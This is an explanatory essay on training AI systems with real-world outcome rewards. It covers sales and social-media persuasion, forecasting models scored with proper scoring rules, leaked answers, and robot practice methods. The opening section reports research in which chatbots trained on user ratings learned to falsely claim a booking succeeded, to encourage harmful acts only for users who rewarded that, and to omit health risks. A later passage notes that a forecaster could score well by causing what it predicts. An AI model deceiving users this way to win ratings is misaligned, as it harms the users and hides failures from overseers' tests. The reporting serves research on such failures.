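A sale is a grounded reward for selling, but customers decide to buy before they know whether the product will benefit them. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models on the choices of simulated customers, voters and social media users. With one of the training methods, simulated customers preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches to the original model's about 56% of the time, and real people preferred them at nearly the same rate. The share of pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28% to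 2.60%, or about three more in every thousand.

The effect was larger for the other model, Qwen, on social media, where its disinformation rate rose from 1.66% to 4.79% as it won more engagement. Llama's rate fell from 7.78% to 5.53% in the same setting. Both models produced more harmful content on the other four measures, so the tendency is fairly consistent, but most of the changes were small in absolute terms.

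*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) reports much more extreme behaviour in Llama-3-8B after training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one task, the chatbot learned to say that it had booked a trip when the booking system had returned an error the user couldn't see. In another, it learned to encourage people who wanted to take drugs or commit violence. When only 2% of users gave such encouragement good ratings, it learned to recognise them from their descriptions and behaved properly with everyone else. A test that averaged over all users, like the one OpenAI ran before releasing its update, could easily miss this.

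A rating given once the user reached the airport would have corrected for the false booking. Delaying the rating would have helped less in a third task, where users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The simulated users acted and then rated the chatbot's later messages. Those who went ahead had a pleasant experience and gave higher ratings, so the chatbot learned to leave out the risks. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this set-up is unrealistic, but the problem is general, because an action's good consequences can arrive before its bad ones.

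In Liang and colleagues' theory, if a rater sees the first n steps, the unseen steps can account for at most a fraction γⁿ of the largest possible difference in utility. With monthly steps and a discount factor γ of 0.99, that fraction is still 89% after a year, and the diseases that smoking causes usually take decades to appear.

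## Training on predictions that later events settle

A question such as "Will the central bank cut interest rates by 30 June?" has an answer by a set date, whereas advice about smoking can take decades to prove right or wrong. Researchers can train a language model on such dated questions much as they train one on mathematics problems, checking its predictions against what happened instead of an answer key.

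### From a frozen date to a reward

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, use the method in a simple form:

1. Choose a date and freeze a collection of news articles at that point, so that the model can read nothing published later.
2. Using only those articles, write a yes-or-no question about an event that later news should settle.
3. Run the model on the question several times (four in this study), so that each attempt reasons separately and ends with a probability.
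4. Have a separate language model read later news and report whether the event happened.
5. Score each probability against the outcome.
6. Adjust the model so that attempts scoring above the group's average become more likely and the others less likely.

The researchers chose events that had already happened, so they didn't have to wait for the outcomes. The events all came after the training cutoff of their model, Qwen3-32B, so it couldn't have memorised the answers. The checker in step 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, had access to the later news but not to the forecasts.

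Most studies of this kind carry out step 6 with a version of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). Some other algorithms train a second network to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the average reward of several attempts at the same question instead:

Aᵢ = rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_K)

Here rᵢ is the reward for attempt i, K is the number of attempts, and Aᵢ is the advantage. The original algorithm also divides this difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and this division causes problems in forecasting.

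### The log and Brier scores

If a model's reward were the probability it gave to the outcome that occurred, training would push its forecasts toward certainty. Suppose an event has a true chance of 0.7 and the model forecasts q. Its expected reward is 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q), or 0.3 + 0.4q, which is highest when q is 1.

A proper scoring rule avoids this, because its expected value is best when the forecaster states its true belief. The two most common are:

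log score = y · ln(q) + (1 − y) · ln(1 − q)

Brier score = (q − y)²

In both, y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A higher log score is better, but a lower Brier score is better, so developers use the negative of the Brier score as a reward. For the event with a true chance of 0.7, three forecasts compare as follows:

| Forecast | Log score if it happens | Log score if it doesn't | Expected log score | Expected Brier score |
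|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.11 | −2.30 | −0.76 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | −0.36 | −1.20 | −0.61 | 0.21 |
| 0.6 | −0.51 | −0.92 | −0.63 | 0.22 |

The honest forecast does best on both. The expected Brier score is the squared distance between the forecast and 0.7, plus 0.21 that no forecaster can avoid. A forecast of 0.9 therefore has the same expected Brier score as one of 0.5.

A model can't learn this from a single event. If the event happens, the 0.9 forecast scores best of the three and training reinforces it. Over many events with the same 70% chance, however, the average advantages under the log score are −0.10 for the 0.9 forecast, +0.06 for 0.7 and +0.04 for 0.6.

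The log score has no lower limit, so one confident mistake can dominate a training batch. *Future-as-Label* used the log score but kept every forecast between 0.001 and 0.999. The Brier score can't exceed 1, which may be why some other teams have found it more stable.

Researchers also measure calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur. To calculate the expected calibration error, they sort forecasts into bins, find the gap between the average forecast and the actual frequency in each bin, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more forecasts. If events forecast at 90% happen 70% of the time, the gap in that bin is 0.2. Good calibration alone doesn't make forecasts very useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't show which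 days are more likely to be rainy.

### Results from past events

*Future-as-Label* trained Qwen3-32B on 5,120 questions that a language model had generated from the news. It then tested the model on 293 questions that people had written for Metaculus, a forecasting website. Training improved the model's Brier score from 0.247 to 0.179 and cut its calibration error from 0.218 to 0.104. The much larger Qwen3-235B, without this training, had a Brier score of 0.211.

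Always answering 0.5 gives a Brier score of 0.25 and a log score of −0.693. The untrained model's log score was worse, at −0.721.

A stronger starting model leaves less room for such easy gains. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* describes how Mantic, which builds forecasting systems, trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 questions. The model's score rose from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above Gemini 3 Pro's, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100.

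The post compares the model with a baseline that gives every question a probability of 18.8%, the share of similar questions that resolved yes in the previous Metaculus tournament. This baseline would have scored 22.3, so more than half of the untrained model's score could have come from knowing that most of the events people ask about don't happen. Training added something beyond that knowledge. *Future-as-Label* has no such baseline, so it is harder to tell how much of its gain came from the same knowledge.

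Mantic's system researched each question before training began and stored the results, so training affected only how the model turned research into a probability. Without the research and Mantic's forecasting tools, the gain was 3 points instead of 7. The training questions ran until December 2025, but the test questions came from a tournament in the second quarter of that year, so the model could have learned later facts that helped it on the test.

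A guess on a yes-or-no question is often right by luck, so *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) uses open-ended questions, such as who would be the new prime minister of Ukraine by 17 July 2025. The model gives an answer and a probability q that it is right. Under the paper's version of the Brier score, a right answer earns 1 − (q − 1)² and a wrong one earns −q².

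This rule is proper, but the model trained with it answered "Unknown" about 40% of the time. If a model has a 10% chance of naming the right person, guessing with a stated probability of 10% earns an expected reward of only 0.01, while answering "Unknown" with a probability near 0 earns about 0. Adding 1 point for a correct answer raised the expected reward for that guess to 0.11 and reduced "Unknown" to about 4% of answers. The finished 8-billion-parameter model, OpenForecaster, matched some much larger models.

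### How GRPO can cause overconfidence

Dividing by the standard deviation makes updates similar in size from one question to the next, but in forecasting the spread of the rewards depends on what happened. For the three forecasts in the table, the standard deviation of the log scores is 0.17 if the event happens and 0.60 if it doesn't. Dividing by these numbers enlarges the 0.9 forecast's advantage when the event happens much more than it enlarges its penalty when the event doesn't. The average advantages become +0.50 for 0.9, almost exactly 0 for 0.7, and −0.50 for 0.6, so training now favours the overconfident forecast.

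Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, demonstrated this on artificial events whose true probabilities they knew. With the division, forecasts went to the highest or lowest value available, and the calibration error was 0.239. Without it, the error was 0.002. When they trained Qwen3-4B to predict the results of real gene experiments, the error was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it. Accuracy hardly changed in either case, so a developer who counted only right and wrong answers would have missed the problem.

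*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) had already reported the same effect with real news. The team trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events. With standard GRPO, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. Without the division by the standard deviation of the rewards, the share was 7.9%, but some answers mixed English with Chinese or turned into gibberish, and the team had to add penalties for both.

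Their best results came from adding about 100,000 generated questions, using another algorithm that doesn't divide, and combining seven forecasts per question. This gave a Brier score of 0.190 on 1,265 later questions, compared with 0.202 for OpenAI's o1 and 0.151 for Polymarket's prices.

In a simulation, buying or shorting one share on every question earned $52 on an outlay of $433. A forecaster can make money while being less accurate than the market, because it only has to be on the right side of the price more often than the price implies. Nearly all the profit came from questions the market had priced between 40% and 60%. But the simulation assumed every trade went through within a cent of the last price, and the untrained models also made money.

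### FutureWorld

In *FutureWorld*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a system that waits for events to happen before training an agent on its forecasts of them. At 20:00 each day, the system issues 500 questions due to resolve the next day, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas will be 84–85°F. The agent has to search the web at least once before it gives a probability, and the system stores its searches and reasoning. At 20:30 the following day, the system collects the outcomes, scores the stored forecasts with the negative Brier score and updates the agent.

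The trial ran for eight days with three small models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers saved a copy of each model every day, then tested all the copies and the untrained originals on the same 500 new questions. Accuracy generally rose from one day's copy to the next, while the Brier score and calibration error fell, and most subject areas improved. The trained models also did better than the untrained ones on five days of mixed questions, including multiple-choice and numerical ones, although there were at most 50 a day.

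Questions that resolve within a day avoid most of the delay that slows other real-world feedback, but on average 35.65% of questions had no answer available by the evening deadline, and the system discarded them. At that rate, eight days of training would have used about 2,600 outcomes instead of 4,000. Postponed and cancelled events are among those likely to lack an answer, so the agent may get little practice at predicting that something will be called off.

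The great advantage of a live system is that an answer can't leak before it exists.

### Leaked answers

Tests on past events depend on keeping later information out, which is hard with an ordinary search engine. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, searched Google for pages on 393 resolved questions, with its date filter set to exclude anything published after each question opened. For 41% of the questions, at least one page still revealed the answer.

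In one case, the date filter returned a missile database first published in 2017, but its pages listed launches up to 2023. In another, a 2016 article leaked later information only through a "related articles" box with news from December 2023. The order of search results can also leak later information. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a search for "October 7" restricted to pages from before 2022, which prominently returned articles about conflict in the Middle East. Those articles would probably not have ranked so highly before the date became associated with the conflict between Israel and Hamas in 2023.

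Leaks have a large effect on scores. El Lahib and colleagues tested gpt-oss-120b on 93 questions from 2025 for which the search had revealed the answer. Its Brier score improved from 0.242 with clean pages to 0.108 with the pages that leaked most. The clean pages barely helped, since it scored 0.244 with no pages.

When Chandak and colleagues generated forecasting questions from news articles, over 40% of the questions they selected contained the answer. Training on the unfiltered set made the model worse at forecasting, probably because it learned to look for the answer in the question. Training helped once they removed the leaked answers.

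Chandak and colleagues took their news from fixed monthly archives and excluded anything from the month before an event. In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, Levy (2026) gave models a tool for reading Wikipedia's revisions, which show a page as it was on a given day. Neither method removes what the model learned in pretraining. Thinking Machines' public recipe, *Forecasting with RL*, notes that Qwen3.8, one of the models it uses, reportedly gives early 2025 as its own cutoff date, but that the model's developer hasn't confirmed this.

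### Agents that learn to search

Two papers from October 2026 trained agents to gather their own evidence about past events. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter model on 2,113 Polymarket questions. The agent could search the web, read pages and look up financial data, with filters to block later information and the market's price. On 265 test questions, it had a "soft-Brier" score of 0.254 (lower is better). Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.256, and three other leading models scored higher still. The paper presents this result as beating frontier models.

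Soft-Brier is the ordinary Brier score, except that a missing forecast counts as 0.25. Always answering 0.5 also scores 0.25, as does never answering. Every model in the comparison scored slightly worse than that. The questions were hard because the researchers had left out those that were nearly settled according to market prices, but a better score was possible, since the market prices themselves scored 0.189. A lead of 0.002 on 265 questions is too small to mean much.

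Training reduced the calibration error from 0.185 to 0.128, and the agent learned to answer nearly every question, up from 79%. It also made fewer searches, which Afifi and colleagues interpret as greater discipline. One of their transcripts makes these changes look less impressive, because the trained agent scored well while relying on outdated information. The question, from June 2026, was whether Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by the end of the month. The agent searched for Trump's positions in the 2024 campaign and listed as uncertain whether he would moderate them "if elected". It gave a probability of 20%, and the question resolved no, so the forecast received an excellent Brier score of 0.04.

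Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence in *ALPHABET* that this kind of training works. They trained GLM-4.5-Air on 1,028 events, averaging almost four forecast dates each. On later events, its Brier score fell from 0.731 to 0.626, compared with 0.668 when it was trained on only one date per event. Spreading the probability evenly across the possible answers scored 0.771. These scores are higher than the others because many questions had several possible answers and the formula adds up the squared errors for all of them.

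To see what the agent had learned, Ye and colleagues gave the same readers the articles found by its trained and untrained versions. Forecasts based on the trained version's articles were only 0.011 to 0.016 better. When both versions read the same articles, the trained one forecast better by about 0.06, and with no articles it was still 0.035 better. Most of the improvement therefore came from turning information into probabilities, and a smaller part from finding better information. The crowd still forecast much better than the agent, typically giving about 1.5 times as much probability to the outcome that occurred.

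### Good scores for bad reasoning

Other forecasts have shown the same problem as the Iran one. In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026) examined 150 attempts by leading agents to answer 30 live Polymarket questions. Attempts with reasoning errors were right about as often as attempts without them. The sample is small, but it suggests that an outcome reward will often reinforce poor reasoning, at least until there are enough questions for luck to average out.

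Chai and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter model using grades from a second language model instead of outcomes. The grader scored the model's searches, evidence, inferences, probabilities and notes against a rubric, and gave −1 for serious faults such as invented facts. In Silver and Sutton's terms, this is prejudgement. The trained model had a Brier score of 0.147 on 126 questions from around the start of September 2026, compared with 0.205 for GPT-5.5 and 0.134 for the market.

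This result suggests that good forecasters may not have to learn from outcomes, but part of the gain had other causes. The untrained model scored 0.221, a better system for keeping notes brought this to 0.193, and training it to imitate examples brought it to 0.162 before the rubric had any effect. The researchers also didn't train the same system on outcomes, so we don't know which reward would have worked better. A rubric can penalise only the mistakes that its writers thought of and its grader can detect, so it doesn't protect against inherited blind spots.

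### Checkers and market odds

The automated checker that decides what happened can make mistakes, and a model trained on its verdicts learns to predict those verdicts, including the wrong ones. If the checker is wrong at random 5% of the time, the best forecast for an event with a true chance of 70% becomes 0.95 × 0.7 + 0.05 × 0.3, or 68%, which does little harm. One-sided errors are worse: if the checker misses a fifth of the events that happened because few newspapers covered them, the best forecast falls to 56%. The model will then underestimate the chance of poorly reported events, and its calibration will still look fine when measured with the same checker.

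*Future-as-Label* discarded questions that its checker couldn't confidently resolve. FutureWorld avoided much of this problem by writing separate rules for each source and reading results from structured data where it could.

An agent can also get a good score by looking up the odds on a prediction market. FutureWorld didn't block such sites, so some of its agents' improvement may have come from learning to use them, an advantage Han and colleagues acknowledge. Afifi and colleagues' models all scored between 0.186 and 0.215 when they could look up the market price, close to the crowd's 0.189. Hiding the price worsened the leading models' scores by 0.055 to 0.075, several times more than any training effect the team measured.

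An agent that copies market odds is still rewarded according to what happens, but the odds reflect human beliefs, so the agent will share the crowd's mistakes. The reward gives it only a weak incentive to correct them. If the market odds imply a 60% chance and the true chance is 70%, copying the market worsens the agent's Brier score by an average of only 0.01. It would take a few hundred similar questions to distinguish this difference from luck.

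Sources disagree about whether AI forecasters have already overtaken people. *AI forecasting in 2026: what 11 analyses say* reports that professional forecasters still beat individual bots on Metaculus's live questions as of May, and that most claims that bots have caught up are based on past questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* disagrees, citing people who say their systems are beating prediction markets and the stock market by wide margins. Neither position provides much evidence about training on outcomes, because most of the leading systems combine an ordinary frontier model with research tools.

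### Whether the skill carries over

Some of what models learn from forecasting transfers to other tasks. OpenForecaster became better calibrated on SimpleQA, GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro, which test factual knowledge and reasoning rather than forecasting. A developer could use better calibration to make a model say "I don't know" when its confidence is low, instead of making something up.

But training can fail to transfer even from one type of forecast to another. Chandak and colleagues found that training only on open-ended questions didn't improve a model's results on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, so they trained on both. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) reports that ability in a subject doesn't guarantee good predictions about it. None of these tests measured whether a model that forecasts better also gives better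 advice.

### Prediction without intervention

Advice requires predicting what an action would cause, and a model can forecast well without being able to do that. Suppose 80 of 100 troubled firms hire a turnaround consultant, as do 20 of 100 healthy firms. The consultant reduces a troubled firm's risk of bankruptcy from 50% to 40% and a healthy firm's from 10% to 5%.

Among the 100 firms that hire the consultant, 33 go bankrupt, compared with 18 of the 100 that don't. A model that knows only whether a firm hired the consultant should therefore forecast 33% or 18%, and any proper scoring rule will reward it for doing so. An owner who took these forecasts as advice would avoid the consultant, even though hiring one helps every firm. If all 200 firms hired the consultant, 22.5% would fail, and if none did, 30% would. Statisticians write the difference as:

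P(bankrupt | hired) = 0.33, but P(bankrupt | do(hire)) = 0.225

The word "do" means that someone makes the firm hire the consultant, regardless of its condition.

If the news reveals which firms were in trouble, a model can compare firms in similar condition and may reach the right conclusion without intervening. But its score won't show when important information is missing, because forecasts of 33% and 18% are perfectly calibrated even without that information.

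A model can also learn from interventions that people have carried out. Bereket and Leskovec used data from experiments in which biologists had altered particular genes and recorded the effects. The model was therefore learning to predict the results of actions, though people still had to choose and perform them.

Passive training also assumes that a forecast doesn't affect the event. If a bank's customers read that it has a 60% chance of failing, they may withdraw their money and make failure more likely. A model rewarded for the accuracy of live forecasts that many people read could score well by causing what it predicts. Training on past events at least rules this out, because no forecast can change them.

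## Robots that improve through physical practice

When a robot makes a mistake while folding a shirt, the shirt ends up in a different position and the robot has to continue from there, whereas a forecaster can be wrong about an election without changing the result.

Developers usually teach robots by demonstration. A person moves the robot's arms by remote control, and a neural network learns to produce the same movements from the same camera images. According to *π*0.6* (2025), an announcement from the American start-up Physical Intelligence, it isn't hard to get a robot to succeed half the time this way, but it is very hard to get it to succeed every time.

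The main reason is that small errors compound. If the robot grips a shirt slightly too far from the seam, it faces a situation that the demonstrations hardly cover, so its next error is likely to be bigger. Suppose a task takes 50 movements and the robot slips on 1% of them. If it recovers from nine slips in ten, it will finish 95% of the time. If it recovers from half, it will finish 78% of the time, and if it never recovers, about 60%. Skilled demonstrators rarely slip, so their recordings contain few recoveries to copy.

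Demonstrations also limit speed, because a robot that copies slow, careful teleoperation will be slow too. Training on recordings of the robot's own attempts helps only if something distinguishes the good actions from the bad ones. Otherwise, the robot will learn to repeat its mistakes.

### Vision-language-action models

Most of the recent research uses vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take camera images and a verbal instruction and output robot movements. Developers start with a model pretrained on images and text from the web, then train it further on robot data (Kadam and Parsa, 2026, *Vision-Language-Action Models*). The first VLA, Google's RT-2, represented movements as text tokens so that a language model could generate them the same way it generates words. *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) compares RT-2's arrival in July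 2023 to that of GPT-3.

In tests of Physical Intelligence's earlier model π0.5, web data mainly helped with objects that were missing from the robot data. Data from other robots and places mattered more for working in unfamiliar homes.

The company's next model, π0.6, combines a language model of 4 billion parameters with an "action expert" of 860 million. It takes three camera images, the positions of the robot's joints and an instruction such as "make me an espresso", and produces an action chunk, a sequence of 50 small movements that lasts one second. The action expert starts with random numbers and refines them over several steps into a smooth movement. This technique, called flow matching, makes it hard to calculate how probable a given movement was, and the policy-gradient updates used in reinforcement learning on language models need that probability.

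### How RECAP works

RECAP, short for "RL with Experience and Corrections via Advantage-conditioned Policies", avoids the problem by turning reinforcement learning into a form of labelled imitation. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, started with a version of π0.6 that they had already trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. For each task, they fine-tuned it on demonstrations of that task and then went through these steps one or more times:

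1. The robot attempts the task many times. A person labels each attempt as a success or a failure, and in some attempts an operator takes over to correct a mistake.
2. A second network, the value function, learns from all the attempts so far to predict how many steps remain until success.
3. The change in this prediction shows whether each action was better or worse than usual, and the action gets the text label "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative".
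4. The policy trains on all the recorded actions, good and bad, with the label as an extra input. When the robot later works on its own, the input is always "Advantage: positive".

The reward is −1 for every step, 0 for a final step that ends in success, and a large negative number for one that ends in failure. In a successful attempt, the return from any moment is therefore minus the number of steps remaining. The advantage of an action is:

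A(oₜ, aₜ) = rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + rₜ₊ₙ₋₁ + V(oₜ₊ₙ) − V(oₜ)

Here oₜ is what the robot observes at step t, aₜ is its action, and V is the value function's prediction. Amin and colleagues set n to 50, or about a second of movement.

A conference version of the paper, by Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2026), includes an attempt in which the robot's left arm swings up and crumples a shirt it has already folded. Suppose that just before the swing, the value function predicts 1,000 more steps, so V is −1,000. A second (50 steps) later, with the shirt crumpled, it predicts 1,600. (These numbers are invented, and the real system rescales its predictions to between −1 and 0.) The advantage of the swing is −50 − 1,600 + 1,000 = −650, so it gets a negative label. If the robot had worked at the expected pace, the prediction would have fallen to 950 and the advantage would have been 0. If the robot then smooths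 out the shirt faster than expected, so that 50 steps reduce the prediction from 1,600 to 1,500, the advantage is +50.

The robot went on to fold the shirt, so the attempt counted as a success. A method that simply copied successful attempts would have copied the swing too.

The value function can also trace a failure to an earlier cause, a problem called credit assignment. If the robot picks up an espresso machine's portafilter (the handled holder for the ground coffee) at a bad angle, it may struggle to insert it several seconds later. After training on enough of these attempts, the value function should predict a worse outcome as soon as the robot makes the bad grasp.

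An action is labelled positive if its advantage is above a threshold. Amin and colleagues generally set the threshold so that about 40% of the actions in new attempts passed. For T-shirts and shorts, which the robot already folded reliably but slowly, they let only about 10% pass so that the label would favour speed.

Bayes' rule shows what the label does to the policy:

π(a | positive) = π(a) · P(positive | a) / P(positive)

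Suppose the robot started a fold from the sleeve in half of its recorded attempts and from the hem in the other half. Starting from the sleeve earned a positive label 20% of the time and starting from the hem 60%, so 40% of all attempts earned one. With the label set to positive, the robot will start from the hem with a probability of 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.4, or 75%. This is an improvement, but it comes from favoring the more successful of two methods that the robot or its operators had already tried.

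### What practice added

Amin and colleagues compared the final models with versions that had learned each task from demonstrations but hadn't yet practised it.

| Task | Time limit | Practice attempts | Change after practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts | 200 seconds | Two rounds of 300, without corrections | 50% more successes per hour |
| Varied laundry, scored on button-up shirts | 500 seconds | 450, plus 287 with corrections | More than twice as many successes per hour, about half the failures |
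| Double espresso | 200 seconds | 414, plus 429 with corrections | More than twice as many successes per hour, about half the failures |
| Box assembly | 600 seconds | Two rounds of 600, each with 360 more that included corrections | Twice as many successes per hour |

The final success rate was above 90% on every task except varied laundry. Physical Intelligence claimed in its announcement that the success rate for espresso had more than doubled, but this doesn't fit the paper's figures. If halving the failures raised the success rate to just over 90%, it must have been about 80% before.

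The company also ran the robots for long periods. One made espresso drinks for 13 hours, another folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours, and a third assembled 59 boxes for a chocolate factory. The success rates come from separate timed trials in the settings where the robots had practised, so they provide little evidence of how well the espresso robot would work in another café.

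T-shirt folding provides the clearest evidence that practice helps, because nobody corrected the robot during either round. Amin and colleagues also used this task to compare RECAP with two established reinforcement-learning methods on the same data, and both produced far fewer successes per hour than RECAP. Results were also worse than with the full method when they removed the robot's own attempts and kept only the demonstrations and corrections.

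Another experiment targeted a single recurring error. The shirt started in a position that often led the robot to fold it incorrectly, and a fold now counted as a success only if the collar was centred and facing up. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. According to the main text, it learned this without any corrections, but the 2025 version's appendix lists 658 attempts with corrections for the same experiment, so it isn't clear how much people helped.

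RECAP produces a separate specialist for each task, but one general model may be able to learn what the specialists learn. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes a single model that performs as well as the fine-tuned specialists. According to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*, its training data included failed and slow attempts, labeled by quality. The model also folded T-shirts 80% of the time on a type of robot for which the company had no folding data.

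### RL Token

Retraining a whole VLA is slow. Each round of RECAP took an average of about 200 hours of computing on an H100, a high-end AI chip. Much of a task may not need it. Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026) points out that picking up a screwdriver may be easy, while aligning it quickly with a tiny screw is much harder.

In *RL Token*, Xu, Springenberg and colleagues (2026) therefore froze the VLA and trained two small networks to improve on its movements during the hardest part of a task. The VLA's internal activations are too large for a small network to learn from in a few hours, so the researchers first trained an encoder to compress the activations into a single vector, the RL token. A decoder had to reconstruct the original activations from this vector, so the encoder had to keep most of the useful information.

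One of the small networks, the critic, estimates the return from a movement. The other, the actor, receives the VLA's suggested movement and outputs a revised one. Training reduces this loss:

loss = −Q(x, a) + β · ‖a − ã‖²

Here x is the RL token together with the robot's joint or arm position, Q is the critic's estimate, a is the actor's movement, and ã is the VLA's suggestion. The second term keeps the actor close to the suggestion, much as the drift penalty keeps a chatbot close to its starting model. At first the critic's estimates are poor, and the actor could easily end up copying the VLA. To prevent this, Xu and colleagues left the suggestion out of the actor's input in a random share of the training examples.

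They tested the method on driving a small screw, fastening a zip tie, and plugging in an Ethernet cable and a charger. On the screw task, success rose from 20% to 65%. This task was difficult because the tip of the screwdriver was 10 cm from the robot's grip, so a slight turn of the wrist moved the tip a long way. The Ethernet and charger tasks were easier, and the VLA already did them fairly reliably, but the trained robot completed the critical phase about three times as fast. Each task required between 15 minutes and 5 hours of robot data, not counting resets.

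The hardest phases lasted between 250 and 1,000 control steps, and the only reward came at the end. Xu and colleagues had the actor choose ten steps at a time, which reduced a phase of 500 steps to 50 decisions. With one step per decision, the robot couldn't reliably match the original VLA. Removing the penalty for departing from the VLA's suggestion reduced performance the most. Without it, the actor had to search the whole range of possible movements, guided only by a critic that was still learning.

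### Ninety-six robots

The strongest result since then comes from *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), which used a much larger fleet of up to 96 two-armed AgiBot robots. The robots practised tabletop tasks and shared what they recorded. Researchers trained the starting policies on demonstrations and corrections. After that, people only labelled the outcomes, reset the scenes and watched for danger.

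The learning method is simpler than RECAP and has no value function. The policy trains only on successful attempts, and failures determine which parts of those attempts are used most often. When a robot fails, for example while pressing a charger into its slot in a phone box, the system takes up to three seconds of video and joint positions from shortly before the failure and searches the whole fleet's successful attempts for similar moments. It picks the ten best matches, extends each by about a second on either side, and makes those segments more likely to come up in training, so the policy trains more on what robots did when they succeeded from a similar position.

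This is closely related to ordinary reinforcement learning. If success earns a reward of 1 and failure earns 0, multiplying each attempt's update by its reward leaves only the updates from successful attempts.

| Task | Training robots | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flower arrangement | 16 | 98.3% | 99.2% |
| Clothes folding | 16 | 85.8% | 98.3% |
| Phone charging | 16 | 60.0% | 97.5% |
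| Stool assembly | 32 | 81.7% | 93.3% |
| Phone packaging | 96 | 79.2% | 98.3% |

Each figure comes from 120 trials on two robots that had contributed no training data, so the learning transferred to other machines of the same model. The improvement in flower arrangement is one extra success, but the other improvements are substantial.

Practice could also make a policy worse. With eight robots, success on stool assembly and phone packaging fell below the starting level. With 16 robots, the full method, which uses failures to choose which successful attempts to copy, reached 86.7% on phone packaging. A version that sampled all successful attempts equally reached only 64.2%, which was lower than before practice. Each robot practised for the same length of time regardless of fleet size, so larger fleets also collected more data. The experiment therefore can't show whether 16 robots practising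 for six times as long would have matched 96 robots.

The new method also beat versions of RECAP and RL Token on all five tasks, but these comparisons are weak evidence about which method is better. The researchers built both versions themselves, gave RECAP a single round of training and used only one robot for RL Token. On phone packaging, their RECAP model scored 75.0%, lower than the score of the policy it started from.

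### What people contribute

People contributed a great deal to all three projects. They picked the tasks, wrote the criteria for success, provided demonstrations and judged the results. In the RL Token experiments, an operator also decided during training when to switch control from the VLA to the actor.

A person gives the success labels after seeing what happened, so they are human judgements but not, in Silver and Sutton's terms, prejudgements. This matters most when the robot does something its teachers wouldn't have chosen. An expert who watched a robot wiggle a plug against a socket might rate the movement as clumsy. Someone who labels only the outcome will record a success if the plug goes in, whatever they think of the technique. A person's mistakes about what counts as a good result can still affect the labels, but their mistakes about how to achieve it have much less effect.

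RECAP gives every corrective action by a human operator a positive label, even if the value function would have rated it poorly. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that operators can't guarantee the best behaviour and that taking over can disrupt the task, but they found the rule useful for fixing large mistakes. The rule is a form of prejudgement, since it treats an action as good because an expert chose it.

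Even the outcome labels reflect only what the success criteria cover. An espresso counted as a success if the robot completed every step within 200 seconds without a serious mistake, such as spilling the coffee. The criteria did not include taste, so if the robot packed the grounds too loosely and made a thin, sour shot, it would still receive the full reward, and more practice would make it better at making the same drink quickly.

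### Whether robots have found new methods

Xu and colleagues observed the clearest candidate for a new method when their robot plugged in an Ethernet cable. The original VLA approached the port, backed off, adjusted its position and tried again. After training, the robot usually inserted the connector in one fluid movement. If it missed, it kept pressing and wiggled the connector slightly, using the flexibility of the parts to slide it in. None of the demonstrations showed this behaviour. Half of the trained robot's insertions were faster than the fastest demonstration.

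A robot can learn a technique that its teachers never showed it, such as wiggling a stiff cable to plug it in. The teachers probably knew the technique, since most people who have plugged in a stiff cable have done it. They may have left it out because they were operating a robot's arms and grippers.

The same caution applies to speed and reliability. The fleet-trained robots outperformed six human teleoperators on all five tasks, by 16.7 percentage points on average. The teleoperators succeeded 75% of the time on phone packaging, but a person could presumably box a phone by hand far more reliably. The comparison therefore shows that the robots used their hardware better than human operators did.

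None of this resembles AlphaGo's move 37, partly because the robots made too few attempts. If a robot has a 1 in 10,000 chance of trying some unusual technique on each attempt, it has only about a 10% chance of trying it in 1,000 attempts, the most that Xu and colleagues used for any task. Larger fleets make such discoveries more plausible. In the phone-packaging run, each robot finished an attempt about every four minutes, so 96 robots could make roughly 10,000 attempts in the run's seven working hours. That would raise the chance to 63%, although one lucky success might have little influence among thousands of ordinary ones.

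All three methods also make rare techniques less likely by design. They start from human demonstrations, and the RL Token method penalises movements that differ from the VLA's suggestions. Amin and colleagues describe their exploration method as relatively naive, because it relies on randomness in the policy and on human interventions to find new behaviour. Developers have good reason to accept these restrictions, because without them a robot would spend most of its practice making useless movements.

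### Resets, wear and automatic labels

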